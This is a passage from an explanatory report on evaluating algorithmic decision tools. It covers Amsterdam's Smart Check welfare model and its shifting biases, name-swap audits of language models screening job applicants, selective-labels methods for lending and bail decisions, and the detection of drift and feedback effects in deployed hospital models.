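They then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with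 a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

Lighthouse Reports also compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on other measures for this first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
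| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants were worth investigating. This difference also made the bias look smaller on the city's chosen measure, which put the gap at 30%. Among applicants who had done nothing to warrant an investigation, non-Dutch applicants were about 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones.

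The city also measured its caseworkers' bias and found the opposite pattern. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women than men.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants staff had considered worth investigating, they gave less weight to those with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. Among the other applicants, they did the opposite. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people.

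Amsterdam went ahead with a live pilot in 2023. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the city's public register states that the new model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. According to the entry, when the model flagged a case, one employee would check whether it needed an investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

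Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, so both biases had reversed since the first test. Applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model sent more people for investigation than the old process had, and was no better at finding the cases that warranted it.

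The extra investigations happened because more than half of the training cases were ones that staff had considered worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city could have raised it.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a 22% difference. With no underlying bias, a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time. If three times as many people in each group had been wrongly flagged, the difference would still be 22%, but chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time. Judging whether chance could explain a percentage difference therefore also requires the counts behind it.

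The results also depend on the investigators who decided whether a flag was wrong. If they were quicker to find a problem with non-Dutch applicants, fewer flags against those applicants would count as mistakes, and the model would appear biased against Dutch applicants. The city acknowledged that deciding what was worth investigating involved subjective judgement.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

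Some of the people who worked on Smart Check thought the pilot ended too early. Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted about another 12 months to test and improve the model, although he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers who had biases of their own. The city has promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times. In a draft letter to councillors, the city said that a second employee checks every decision on a welfare application and that staff can take training on prejudice. A second employee may catch a colleague's mistake but is less likely to catch a bias they share.

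The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed Smart Check from the start. Its criticism led the city to use fewer features and remove age, but in March 2022 the council still asked the city to abandon the experiment. The council argued that Smart Check affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. One member, Anke van der Vliet, agreed that the existing process also discriminated, and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to focus on the cost of living, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of claimants.

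De Koning thought the council was impossible to persuade because it feared another scandal. The fear was reasonable, since the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to create risk profiles. Benefit recipients elsewhere often share the council's distrust. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slower human decision and a faster automated one with more wrongful refusals. Benefit recipients were less willing than other people to accept the automated decision, and the others overestimated how much recipients would trust it.

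### Language models that screen job applicants

Hiring tools allow a more direct test, because researchers can give a tool two copies of the same application and change only the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan did this with 14 large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. For each of about 6,000 real American job adverts, they created four pairs of fictional candidates, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model was asked whether each candidate should get a phone interview, and had to answer yes or no.

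OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, returned a yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. Its answers differed in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. An earlier field experiment, which sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, found a somewhat smaller gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters.

Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most newer models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align the models with human values caused the reversal. Their audit included only one model from 2023, so it cannot show how typical the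 earlier bias was.

An audit that measures something other than interview decisions may find the opposite. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and describe the candidate, in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior human resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men. A model might be more likely to offer a woman an interview but suggest paying her less, and an employer who tested only one of these decisions would miss the bias in the other.

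Part of the salary gap came from wording. The male versions of the résumés used descriptions such as "technical lead" and the female versions "people manager", on the grounds that people often describe men and women this way. Keita and colleagues then gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when they acted as the senior expert.

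The wording of a job advert can also bias a model's scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that they gave women lower scores when the advert used stereotypically masculine language. An employer could therefore buy a model that had passed an audit and still introduce bias through the wording of its own advert.

Changing names also cannot reveal every kind of bias. If a tool marks down applicants with career gaps, it will treat a man and a woman with the same gap equally, but may still reject more women because more of them have taken time off to raise children. To find this, an auditor would need to compare the results for real applicants. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. In June 2026, a federal judge ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening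 tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

A tool that chose people at random would pass a name-swap audit but be useless to an employer. Narayanan argues that sellers of hiring tools have used bias audits to reassure customers while avoiding independent tests of whether their products can predict job performance. Journalists found that one tool for scoring video interviews gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate.

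## How can accuracy be measured when many outcomes are never seen?

The selective labels problem is that people see outcomes only for cases decided one way. An employer can check whether a hiring tool predicts job performance only among the people it hired, because it never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. Judges never learn whether a defendant they jailed would have come back for trial, and a doctor who doesn't order a test may never learn that the patient had a heart attack. An agency checking for fraud learns the truth about the claims it investigates but rarely about those it lets through.

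### What a lender's records leave open

Suppose a lender's rule approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of those 600 default. The lender refuses the other 400, so nobody knows how many of them would have defaulted. If all 400 would have, the rule was right in 940 cases, or 94%. If none would have, it was right in only 540 cases, or 54%. Having more applicants would not narrow this range if the proportions stayed the same.

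Other measures of performance are just as uncertain:

| Measure | If none of the refused would have defaulted | If all of them would have |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 540 of 1,000, or 54% | 940 of 1,000, or 94% |
| Share of defaulters the rule refused | 0 of 60, or 0% | 400 of 460, or 87% |
| Share of good payers the rule refused (false positive rate) | 400 of 940, or 43% | 0 of 540, or 0% |
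| Share of approved loans that defaulted | 60 of 600, or 10% | 60 of 600, or 10% |

The lender knows only the last figure, which leaves out everyone it refused. The lender also can't compare false positive rates between two groups of applicants, because it doesn't know how many good payers each group contains. Court tools have the same problem. An AUC calculated from released defendants measures how well a tool ranks them, but the tool may rank those whom judges jailed better or worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that studies validating these tools often pay too little attention to how the outcomes came to be observed.

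To state the problem formally, let X be an applicant's record, let D be 1 if the lender approves the loan and 0 if it refuses, and let Y be 1 if the applicant would default. The chance of default for applicants with a given record is then:

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) × P(D = 1 | X) + P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0) × P(D = 0 | X)

A lender can calculate how often it approves or refuses applicants with characteristics X, and how often the approved ones default. It cannot calculate the default rate of those it refused, P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0), where Y = 1 means default and D = 0 means refusal. A model trained on past loans therefore learns the risk of approved applicants, although the lender wants to use it on all applicants.

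This makes it hard to tell whether a new model is better than the old rule. Suppose the new model would also approve 600 people, but would replace 100 people the old rule approved with 100 the old rule refused. Of the 100 people dropped, 25 defaulted. The new model is better if fewer than 25 of the 100 newly approved people would default, but the lender can't tell how many would because it has never lent to any of them.

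### Guessing from similar applicants

An obvious way to estimate whether rejected applicants would have defaulted is to look at approved applicants with similar records. This works if the lender's decisions depended only on the record or on things unrelated to default, but not if the decision-maker saw relevant information that is missing from the data.

Suppose a loan officer interviews 100 applicants with identical records. Twenty mention that they are about to lose their jobs, and the officer refuses them. Of the 80 who get loans, eight default, or 10%. An analyst who sees only the records would guess that 10% of the refused applicants, or two people, would have defaulted. But suppose 12 of them would have. The true default rate for all 100 applicants is then 20%, so if the lender dismisses the officer and approves everyone with this record, it will have twice as many defaults as it expected.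 The analyst would also wrongly conclude that the officer had refused 20 people who were as safe as those who got loans.

The lender's files would look the same whether two or 12 of the refused applicants would have defaulted, so no analysis of those files alone can determine the number. The error can also go the other way. If an officer refuses people out of prejudice, those people may be safer than approved applicants with the same record, and the analyst will then underestimate how many good payers the officer turned away. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations, and notes that earlier methods in computer science assumed there were none.

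Weighting is a more systematic way to use similar cases. Each approved applicant stands in for the refused applicants with the same record, with a weight of 1 / P(D = 1 | X). Suppose loan officers made the 1,000 decisions in the first example. They approved 450 of 500 applicants with steady jobs and 150 of 500 without, and 30 people in each group defaulted. Each approved applicant with a steady job has a weight of 1 / 0.9, or 1.1, and each one without has a weight of 1 / 0.3, or 3.3. The 60 defaults represent 33 + 100, or 133, among all 1,000 applicants. By this estimate, 73 of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, and the officers were right in 61% of cases.

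Weighting still depends on there being no hidden factors, and it also requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of approval, which statisticians call positivity or overlap. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely a reasonable assumption, because people whom any officer would refuse at once never appear among the known outcomes. If a lender follows a fixed rule that uses only what is in the record, there are no hidden factors, but if that rule refuses everyone without a steady job, there are no approved applicants to stand in for them. A small chance of approval may not be enough. If the lender approves one in 200 applicants of some kind, a single loan represents 200 people, and the estimate can swing widely depending on whether that one borrower repays.

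An analyst who doesn't trust these assumptions can report a range instead. For example, the analyst might assume that refused applicants would default at least as often as approved ones, and at most five times as often. Between 40 and 200 of the 400 refused applicants would then have defaulted, and the rule was right in 58% to 74% of cases. *Robust Design and Evaluation* derives bounds on several measures of performance under different assumptions about the hidden factors. The limit of five is a judgment, and somebody who knows the business might defend a lower one. If the 100 people the new model would add are at most twice as likely to default as approved applicants, at most 20 of them will default, fewer than the 25 defaults the model avoids. The lender should then switch, even without knowing exactly how accurate either model is.

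### Approving some refused applicants at random

A lender can also estimate the missing outcomes by lending to a small random share of the people it would normally refuse. Suppose it has 100,000 applicants, in the same proportions as before, and would normally refuse 40,000. It lends to 400 of these, chosen by lottery, and 120 default. The lender can then estimate that 30% of the people it normally refuses would default, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. This puts the accuracy of its rule at about 66%, give or take two points. Without these loans, the lender would know only that the accuracy was between 54% and 94%.

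This method requires no assumption about what the loan officers knew, but the lottery has to be random. If staff quietly remove the applicants who look worst, the estimate will be too optimistic. The lender also has to treat these borrowers like any others, since closer supervision might change how many default. The estimate would be much less precise for a lender with only 1,000 applicants. If it approved 20 of the 400 applicants it would otherwise refuse, the margin of error on a 30% default rate would be about 20 percentage points.

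The main drawback is the cost, which would be $460,000 for the 400 loans if each default loses $5,000 and each good loan earns $500. To lose less, the lender could give safer-looking applicants a higher chance in the lottery. It can correct for the unequal chances by weighting, as long as it gives everyone some chance and records what each person's was. The lottery would also give some good payers a loan they would otherwise have been refused, though people who default may end up worse off than if they had been refused.

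A lottery is harder to justify where a mistake could get somebody killed. A court can hardly release a random share of the defendants whom its judges consider dangerous. With fraud tools, investigators can check a random sample of the claims that the tool did not flag, which shows how much fraud it misses. The control-group cases that DWP mixes in with flagged requests for benefit advances could serve this purpose if it picks them at random. The drawback is that a check may delay an honest claimant's money.

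### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Many courts assign judges to cases by rota, so whether a defendant gets a lenient or a strict judge is largely a matter of chance. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses these differences in leniency to test an algorithm without guessing at missing outcomes, a method called contraction.

Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 120 fail to appear in court. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 80 fail to appear. A researcher can test an algorithm on the 900 people the lenient judge released, because it is known whether each of them appeared. The researcher ranks them by the algorithm's risk score and removes the 200 with the highest scores, as if the algorithm had jailed them. That leaves 700 releases, as many as the strict judge made. If 65 of the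 200 had failed to appear, 55 failures remain among the 700. The strict judge had 80, so the algorithm did better at the same jailing rate.

This result depends on cases being randomly assigned to judges. If the strict judge handled more serious cases, 80 failures might be a good record. The comparison also doesn't test the algorithm entirely on its own, because the lenient judge had already jailed 100 people, perhaps after noticing something in court that the algorithm could not use. If the algorithm would have released some of them, nobody knows how they would have behaved. For the same reason, the method cannot test a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does. If that judge has heard few cases, the results will be imprecise.

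The lenient judge released 200 more people and had 40 more failures to appear. The failure rate among the extra people is 20% only if the lenient judge would have released everyone whom the strict judge released. But the two may disagree about who is risky, and each may release people whom the other would jail.

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, derives bounds that hold even if the judges disagree in this way. Because defendants were assigned to the judges at random, about the same number in each group of 1,000 would fail to appear if everyone were released. That number is at least 120, the failures among people the lenient judge released, and at most 220, the total if all 100 people that judge jailed would also have failed to appear. The strict judge's releases account for 80 failures, so between 40 and 140 of the 300 people that judge jailed would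 have failed to appear, or 13% to 47%. Without the lenient judge's cases, the range would have been 0% to 100%. The strict judge therefore made the right decision in 66% to 76% of cases, compared with a range of 62% to 92% from that judge's records alone.

The range would shrink to a single figure if some judge released everyone. Economists sometimes extrapolate from real judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone, but if no real judge comes close, their estimate can depend heavily on the curve they choose. A later section describes how researchers have used random assignment to estimate whether judges override an algorithm in the right cases.

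### The New York bail simulation

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) made the best-known use of these methods in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which tested whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than New York City's judges. They trained a machine-learning model on defendants whom the judges had released, simulated a policy that jailed defendants in order of predicted risk, and compared the results with those of the judges' actual decisions.

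In the simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The city could not have had both reductions in full. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the only risk New York judges are supposed to consider. At the time, the city's judges jailed about 280 of every 1,000 defendants, according to Rambachan's data. A 41.9% cut would lower that to about 163.

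Any policy that re-ranks all defendants will release some people whom judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated how many crimes these people would commit from the behaviour of released defendants with similar records. If the judges had noticed real signs of danger in some of the jailed defendants that the records did not show, the simulated gains would be too large. The researchers therefore also compared lenient and strict judges, to whom New York assigned cases more or less at random. They still found potentially large gains after allowing for what judges might have seen.

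The assignment of cases to judges is plausibly random, but not perfectly so. Judges in New York rotate through shifts in five county courthouses, and lawyers have little influence over which judge hears a case. Rambachan checked whether lenient and strict judges had received similar defendants and found no clear sign of a difference, except among young Black defendants.

Rambachan also points out that the analysis pools all the judges' decisions. To conclude from it that judges make mistakes, one has to assume that they all have the same priorities, apply them to every kind of defendant, and pick up equally useful information in court. A judge who looks careless in the pooled data may instead be more worried about wrongful detention than the others.

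The simulation also assumes that the court would always follow the algorithm, so its figures are an estimate of what better predictions could achieve under ideal conditions. A later section covers a randomised trial of a bail tool that judges were free to disregard.

### When the decision-maker has other aims

Even a researcher who knew how every defendant would behave might evaluate judges' decisions wrongly, because judges may care about things the researcher did not measure. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. Suppose a judge jails a man accused of assault who has a 20% chance of missing court, and releases a man accused of shoplifting who has a 30% chance. This is a mistake if only court appearances count, but the judge may reasonably think it is much worse for the man accused of assault to disappear.

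Both decisions can make sense under the threshold formula from the first section, F / (F + M), where F is the harm of jailing a person who would have appeared and M is the harm of releasing one who then fails to appear. If F is 3 in both cases and M is 17 for the assault and 3 for the shoplifting, the thresholds are 15% and 50%. The judge should then jail the man charged with assault, whose risk is 20%, and release the man charged with shoplifting, whose risk is 30%.

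The same problem arises outside the courts. A lender may charge a risky applicant enough interest to make the loan profitable, and a manager may hire someone for a rare skill even though that person is likely to leave within a year. An algorithm that reduces defaults or staff turnover may look better than the people it replaces while doing worse at meeting the organisation's goals.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this by checking other outcomes. In their simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve this while also reducing racial disparities. These results answer the objection that judges were accepting more missed court appearances in order to reduce crime or racial disparities. But judges may still have been pursuing aims that nobody recorded, such as keeping a parent at home with a young child.

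Rambachan's test instead looks for decisions that would be mistakes whatever a judge knew or wanted, within certain limits. The researcher first chooses which characteristics might affect a judge's priorities, such as the defendant's race and age, and compares only defendants who share them. The test assumes that other facts, such as previous missed court dates, may affect the judge's view of the risk but not how bad the judge thinks each kind of error is.

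Next, the researcher sorts the defendants into ten levels of predicted risk, using a model trained on people whom other judges released. For each level, the researcher calculates the share of defendants released by the judge who failed to appear. The researcher then uses the lenient judges' cases to set an upper limit on the share of jailed defendants who would have failed to appear if released. Suppose that 45% of the released defendants at a high risk level failed to appear, while at most 30% of the jailed defendants at a low risk level would have. The judge could have jailed 100 more people from the first group and released 100 from the second, which would have led to at least 15 fewer failures to appear with the same number in jail. The judge's private information about the defendants cannot justify the original decisions, because 30% is already the highest rate at which the jailed group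 could have failed to appear.

The test covered arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. After exclusions, the data contained 569,256 cases and 265 judges, but Rambachan tested only the 25 judges with the most cases, who each had at least 5,000. The results depend on which characteristics might affect their priorities:

| What may affect a judge's priorities | Judges who fail the test | After correcting for multiple tests |
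|---|---|---|
| No characteristics | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction is needed because about one judge could fail by chance across 25 tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate. Rambachan (2024) reports that at least 20% of the 25 busiest judges, or five of them, make systematic mistakes. The other 240 judges may be better or worse. Among those 25, the true share could be higher because the test misses any mistake that could be justified by how the jailed defendants might have behaved if released. The mistakes were mostly at the extremes of the risk range, where judges treated very risky and very safe defendants too much alike.

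The omitted payoff problem remains in part. Rambachan proves that if every recorded characteristic can affect a judge's priorities, researchers can never establish a mistake from the data, as long as the jailed defendants could have been at least as risky as the released ones. A judge who fails the test may therefore have misjudged the risks or had an aim the researcher ruled out. For instance, a judge might be lenient toward people with long records of missed court dates because many of them are homeless. Rambachan got similar results after counting rearrests as well as missed court dates, so concern about new crimes does not seem to explain why judges failed the test.

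The 2022 draft also estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed the test. To be cautious, Rambachan assumed the least favourable outcomes for defendants whose behaviour nobody saw, and scored each policy by a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions. Letting the algorithm decide only at the extremes of risk, where the judges made mistakes, was never worse than leaving every decision to them, and was up to 20% better. Letting it decide every case was up to 25% worse for some choices of weights. A likely reason is that the records are less informative in the middle of the risk range, and what the judges learned in court helped them decide those cases. The case for full replacement is therefore weaker than it might appear from the bail simulation.

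### Accuracy and fairness with missing outcomes

A regulator may want to know whether a less discriminatory rule would be just as accurate. In American employment law, for example, a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer equally well and harm that group less. Economists describe this choice with a frontier, the set of rules that can't be made more accurate for either group, or fairer between them, without making one of these worse. If a rule is not on the frontier, there is a better one. But with selective labels, nobody knows exactly how accurate the existing rule or the alternatives are.

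Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show how to find some of these improvements anyway. Wherever an outcome is missing, they assume that the existing rule made the right decision. If another rule still performs better under this assumption, it will perform better whatever the true outcomes are.

If all 400 refused applicants in the lending example would have defaulted, the old rule was right in 940 cases. Now suppose that 40 of the approved applicants share some feature, such as several recent missed payments, and 30 of them defaulted. Refusing all 40 would avoid 30 bad loans and lose 10 good ones, raising the number of correct decisions to 960. If none of the 400 would have defaulted, the number would rise from 540 to 560. Either way, the new rule is right in 20 more cases. Suppose also that the applicants come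 from two groups of 500, each with 20 of these 40 people and 15 of the 30 defaults. Accuracy then improves equally for both groups, and the gap between their approval rates stays the same.

The general method finds the rule with the largest improvement it can guarantee for both groups. It measures accuracy by the share of correct decisions and fairness by the gap in approval rates, so it does not cover measures such as equal false positive rates. It also requires every kind of applicant to include some known defaults and some known repayments, so it cannot be used for a lender that always refuses certain kinds of people. Analysts who assume there are no hidden factors can use weighting to estimate the whole frontier, but they still need every kind of applicant to have some chance of approval. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues were still working on the software and had not published an application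 to real data.

If a test favours the existing rule by assuming that everyone the lender refused would have defaulted, it is much easier to prove that the lender approved too many people than that it refused too many. Such a test would be little help to an applicant who suspects that the lender turned away hundreds of good payers from her neighbourhood. Somebody would have to lend to a few of the refused applicants to find out whether she is right.

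## How does accuracy change after launch, and how is the change detected?

A lender that approves a few applicants it would normally refuse can learn how accurate its rule is this year, but that estimate may be out of date by next year. Drift is a change after launch that alters a model's performance, either in the mix of cases, P(X), or in the chance of the outcome for a given record, P(Y | X). As before, X is a person's record and Y is the outcome. Performance can also change because the supplier has updated the model.

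### Changes in the cases, the outcomes and the model

COVID-19 changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, the warning system described in the first section. The model raised alerts on 9% of patients a day three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, and on 21% three weeks after. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The loss of healthier patients alone would have raised the percentage but not the total number of alerts, yet the daily total rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many. Nobody measured whether the extra alerts were correct, so the study shows that the cases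 changed but not that the model became less accurate.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 to predict which emergency patients a hospital would admit. When the researchers ran it on data from 2018 to 2023, it ranked patients as well as before, with an average AUC of 0.875 compared with 0.860 in training. But the average daily error in the predicted number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42, and performance was worst between 2020 and 2022. The training error was low partly because the researchers had fitted the model to those data, but the link between records and outcomes also seems to have changed. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem, because the AUC doesn't measure calibration.

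An analyst can tell the two kinds of drift apart by reweighting the new cases to match the old mix. Suppose a model makes errors in 5% of cases on one ward and 20% on another. If the first ward's share of cases has fallen from 80% at launch to 50% now, the overall error rate has risen from 8% to 12.5%. Reweighting the new cases to the old 80:20 split returns the error rate to 8%, which shows that only the mix has changed. If the reweighted rate stayed near 12.5%, the model would be doing worse on the same kinds of patients and would probably need retraining.

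A supplier's update can change what a score means. In 2022, Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a second version of its sepsis model that used a different statistical method and that hospitals could tune on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied four health systems that had switched their alerts to the new version. The score at which it caught 60% of sepsis patients was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold, or kept its old one, could therefore get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

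### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A model's measured accuracy can also fall because staff act on its predictions and prevent the outcomes it predicted. Suppose a tool predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, and flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra care, 50 of the flagged patients and 50 of the other 900 would return. Nurses phone every flagged patient and prevent half of the returns in that group, so the share of flagged patients who return falls from 50% to 25%.

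| | Without the calls | With the calls |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who return | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Other patients who return | 50 of 900 | 50 of 900 |
| Precision | 50% | 25% |
| Share of returning patients whom the tool flagged | 50 of 100, or 50% | 25 of 75, or 33% |

This effect is called performativity. The model has not changed, and 25 people have avoided a second hospital stay, but a manager who saw only the measured precision might scrap the tool. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call such a model a victim of its own success and point out that the models that lead to the most successful treatment may look the least accurate.

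Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a correction. Let a be the share of patients flagged, and let e be the change that the model has caused in the share of all patients who have the outcome:

precision without the model's influence = measured precision − e / a

In the example, the calls prevented 25 returns among 1,000 patients, so e is −2.5%. Since a is 10%, the corrected precision is 25% + 25%, or 50%. A hospital cannot observe e, but it can estimate it by multiplying the effect of the treatment by the increase in the share of patients who receive it. Here the calls lower a flagged patient's risk by 25 percentage points on average, and the share of patients called has risen from zero to 10%, so the estimate is also −2.5%.

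The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the treatment's effect. It also assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts, which would be wrong if doctors also looked at the scores of patients who were not flagged. But without the correction, the measured precision was off by about 65% in one of Ansari and colleagues' simulations, when the share of patients treated had risen by 16 percentage points.

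Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance of survival for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure. The hospital withholds the machine and the patient dies, so the prediction looks correct even if the machine would have saved the patient.

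A model can remain accurate while harming patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows when this happens, and finds that a fall in a model's ability to distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients may mean it is helping. To learn whether patients are better off, a hospital has to compare their outcomes with and without the model, for example in a randomised trial.

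### How retraining can make a model worse

Retraining is the usual remedy for drift, but it can make a model rate high-risk patients as low-risk. Suppose the readmission tool flags anyone with a predicted risk above 40%, and most of the flagged patients have heart failure and live alone. In the new data, only 25% of these patients were readmitted, because nurses had phoned them. The retrained model therefore predicts a 25% risk for such patients and stops flagging them. The nurses no longer call, and 50% are readmitted. The next retraining would raise the predicted risk back to 50%, so the hospital could keep starting and stopping the calls.

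In the ECMO example, retraining would make the original mistake harder to find. The hospital has refused the machine to every transplant patient with severe lung failure, so more of them have died, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance of survival for them. Even if the machines improved, the hospital's data would never show that these patients could now benefit.

Adding data on which patients received treatment does not necessarily solve this. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a model may associate treatment with higher risk. Ansari and colleagues warn that its predictions can then be even further from the outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues prefer models that estimate a patient's outcome under each treatment option, ideally using data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, these models again assume that there are no hidden factors.

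In the hospital admission simulation, retraining the model every six months raised its average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining it every three months did no better. But nobody was acting on the simulated predictions, so feedback could not distort the new training data.

### Setting up an alarm

To monitor a model, an organisation chooses a criterion, such as precision of at least 50%, decides which cases will supply the data, and sets a rule for raising an alarm. Running an ordinary significance test every week is a poor rule because a 5% chance of a false alarm each week gives a 93% chance of at least one in a year, even if nothing has changed.

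A control chart plots a running statistic against a limit and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses it. A common version, the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, adds up small deviations. If precision should be at least 50%, each flagged patient who does not return adds 0.5 to the total, and each one who does return subtracts 0.5. As long as precision is 50%, the total fluctuates around zero. If precision drops to 40%, the total rises by 0.1 per flagged patient on average. After 100 flagged patients, it has risen by about 10, while chance alone would typically move it by about 5. After 400, it has risen by about 40, compared with about 10 from chance.

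Nobody knows when a decline will begin, so the test calculates the total from every possible starting point and uses the largest. If it counted only from launch, good results in the first year could offset a later bad month and hide the decline. A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

This chart would raise an alarm about the readmission tool as soon as the nurses started phoning patients. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compared six procedures meant to avoid this mistake. In its simulations, a doctor could book a follow-up appointment for five days after discharge or send the patient home without one, and the model predicted the risk of readmission under each option.

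The procedures combined three criteria with two sources of data. The first criterion required average precision, and the share of low-risk predictions that were right, to stay above set levels. The second applied such levels separately to chosen subgroups of patients. The third and strictest required that the model not be overconfident, meaning its predicted risks could not be more extreme than the actual rates in any group. The data came either from routine care, in which doctors closely followed the model, or from a scheme that partly randomised the appointments.

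After the 500th patient, Feng and colleagues raised the true risk of readmission without changing the model. They did this in 12 settings, which differed in the size of the increase, whether it affected patients with or without an appointment, and whether it affected everyone, a subgroup that the monitors were tracking, or a subgroup that was defined wrongly in the monitors. They set each procedure's limits so that the chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients was at most 10%.

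Of the six checks, the overconfidence check was consistently the most likely to detect the change, and its advantage tended to be larger when the change was small or affected few patients. One reason is that the precision checks need weights, which make the result erratic when few high-risk patients go without an appointment, just as weights did for a lender that rarely approves some kind of applicant. The overconfidence check avoids this problem by comparing each patient's outcome with the risk predicted for the care that patient received.

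Neither precision check was always better than the other. Tracking subgroups helps when the decline is limited to one subgroup, but it splits the data and requires a correction for running several tests. Randomising appointments gave more patients an appointment than routine care did, so it sped up detection when the change affected patients with appointments and slowed it when the change affected patients without them.

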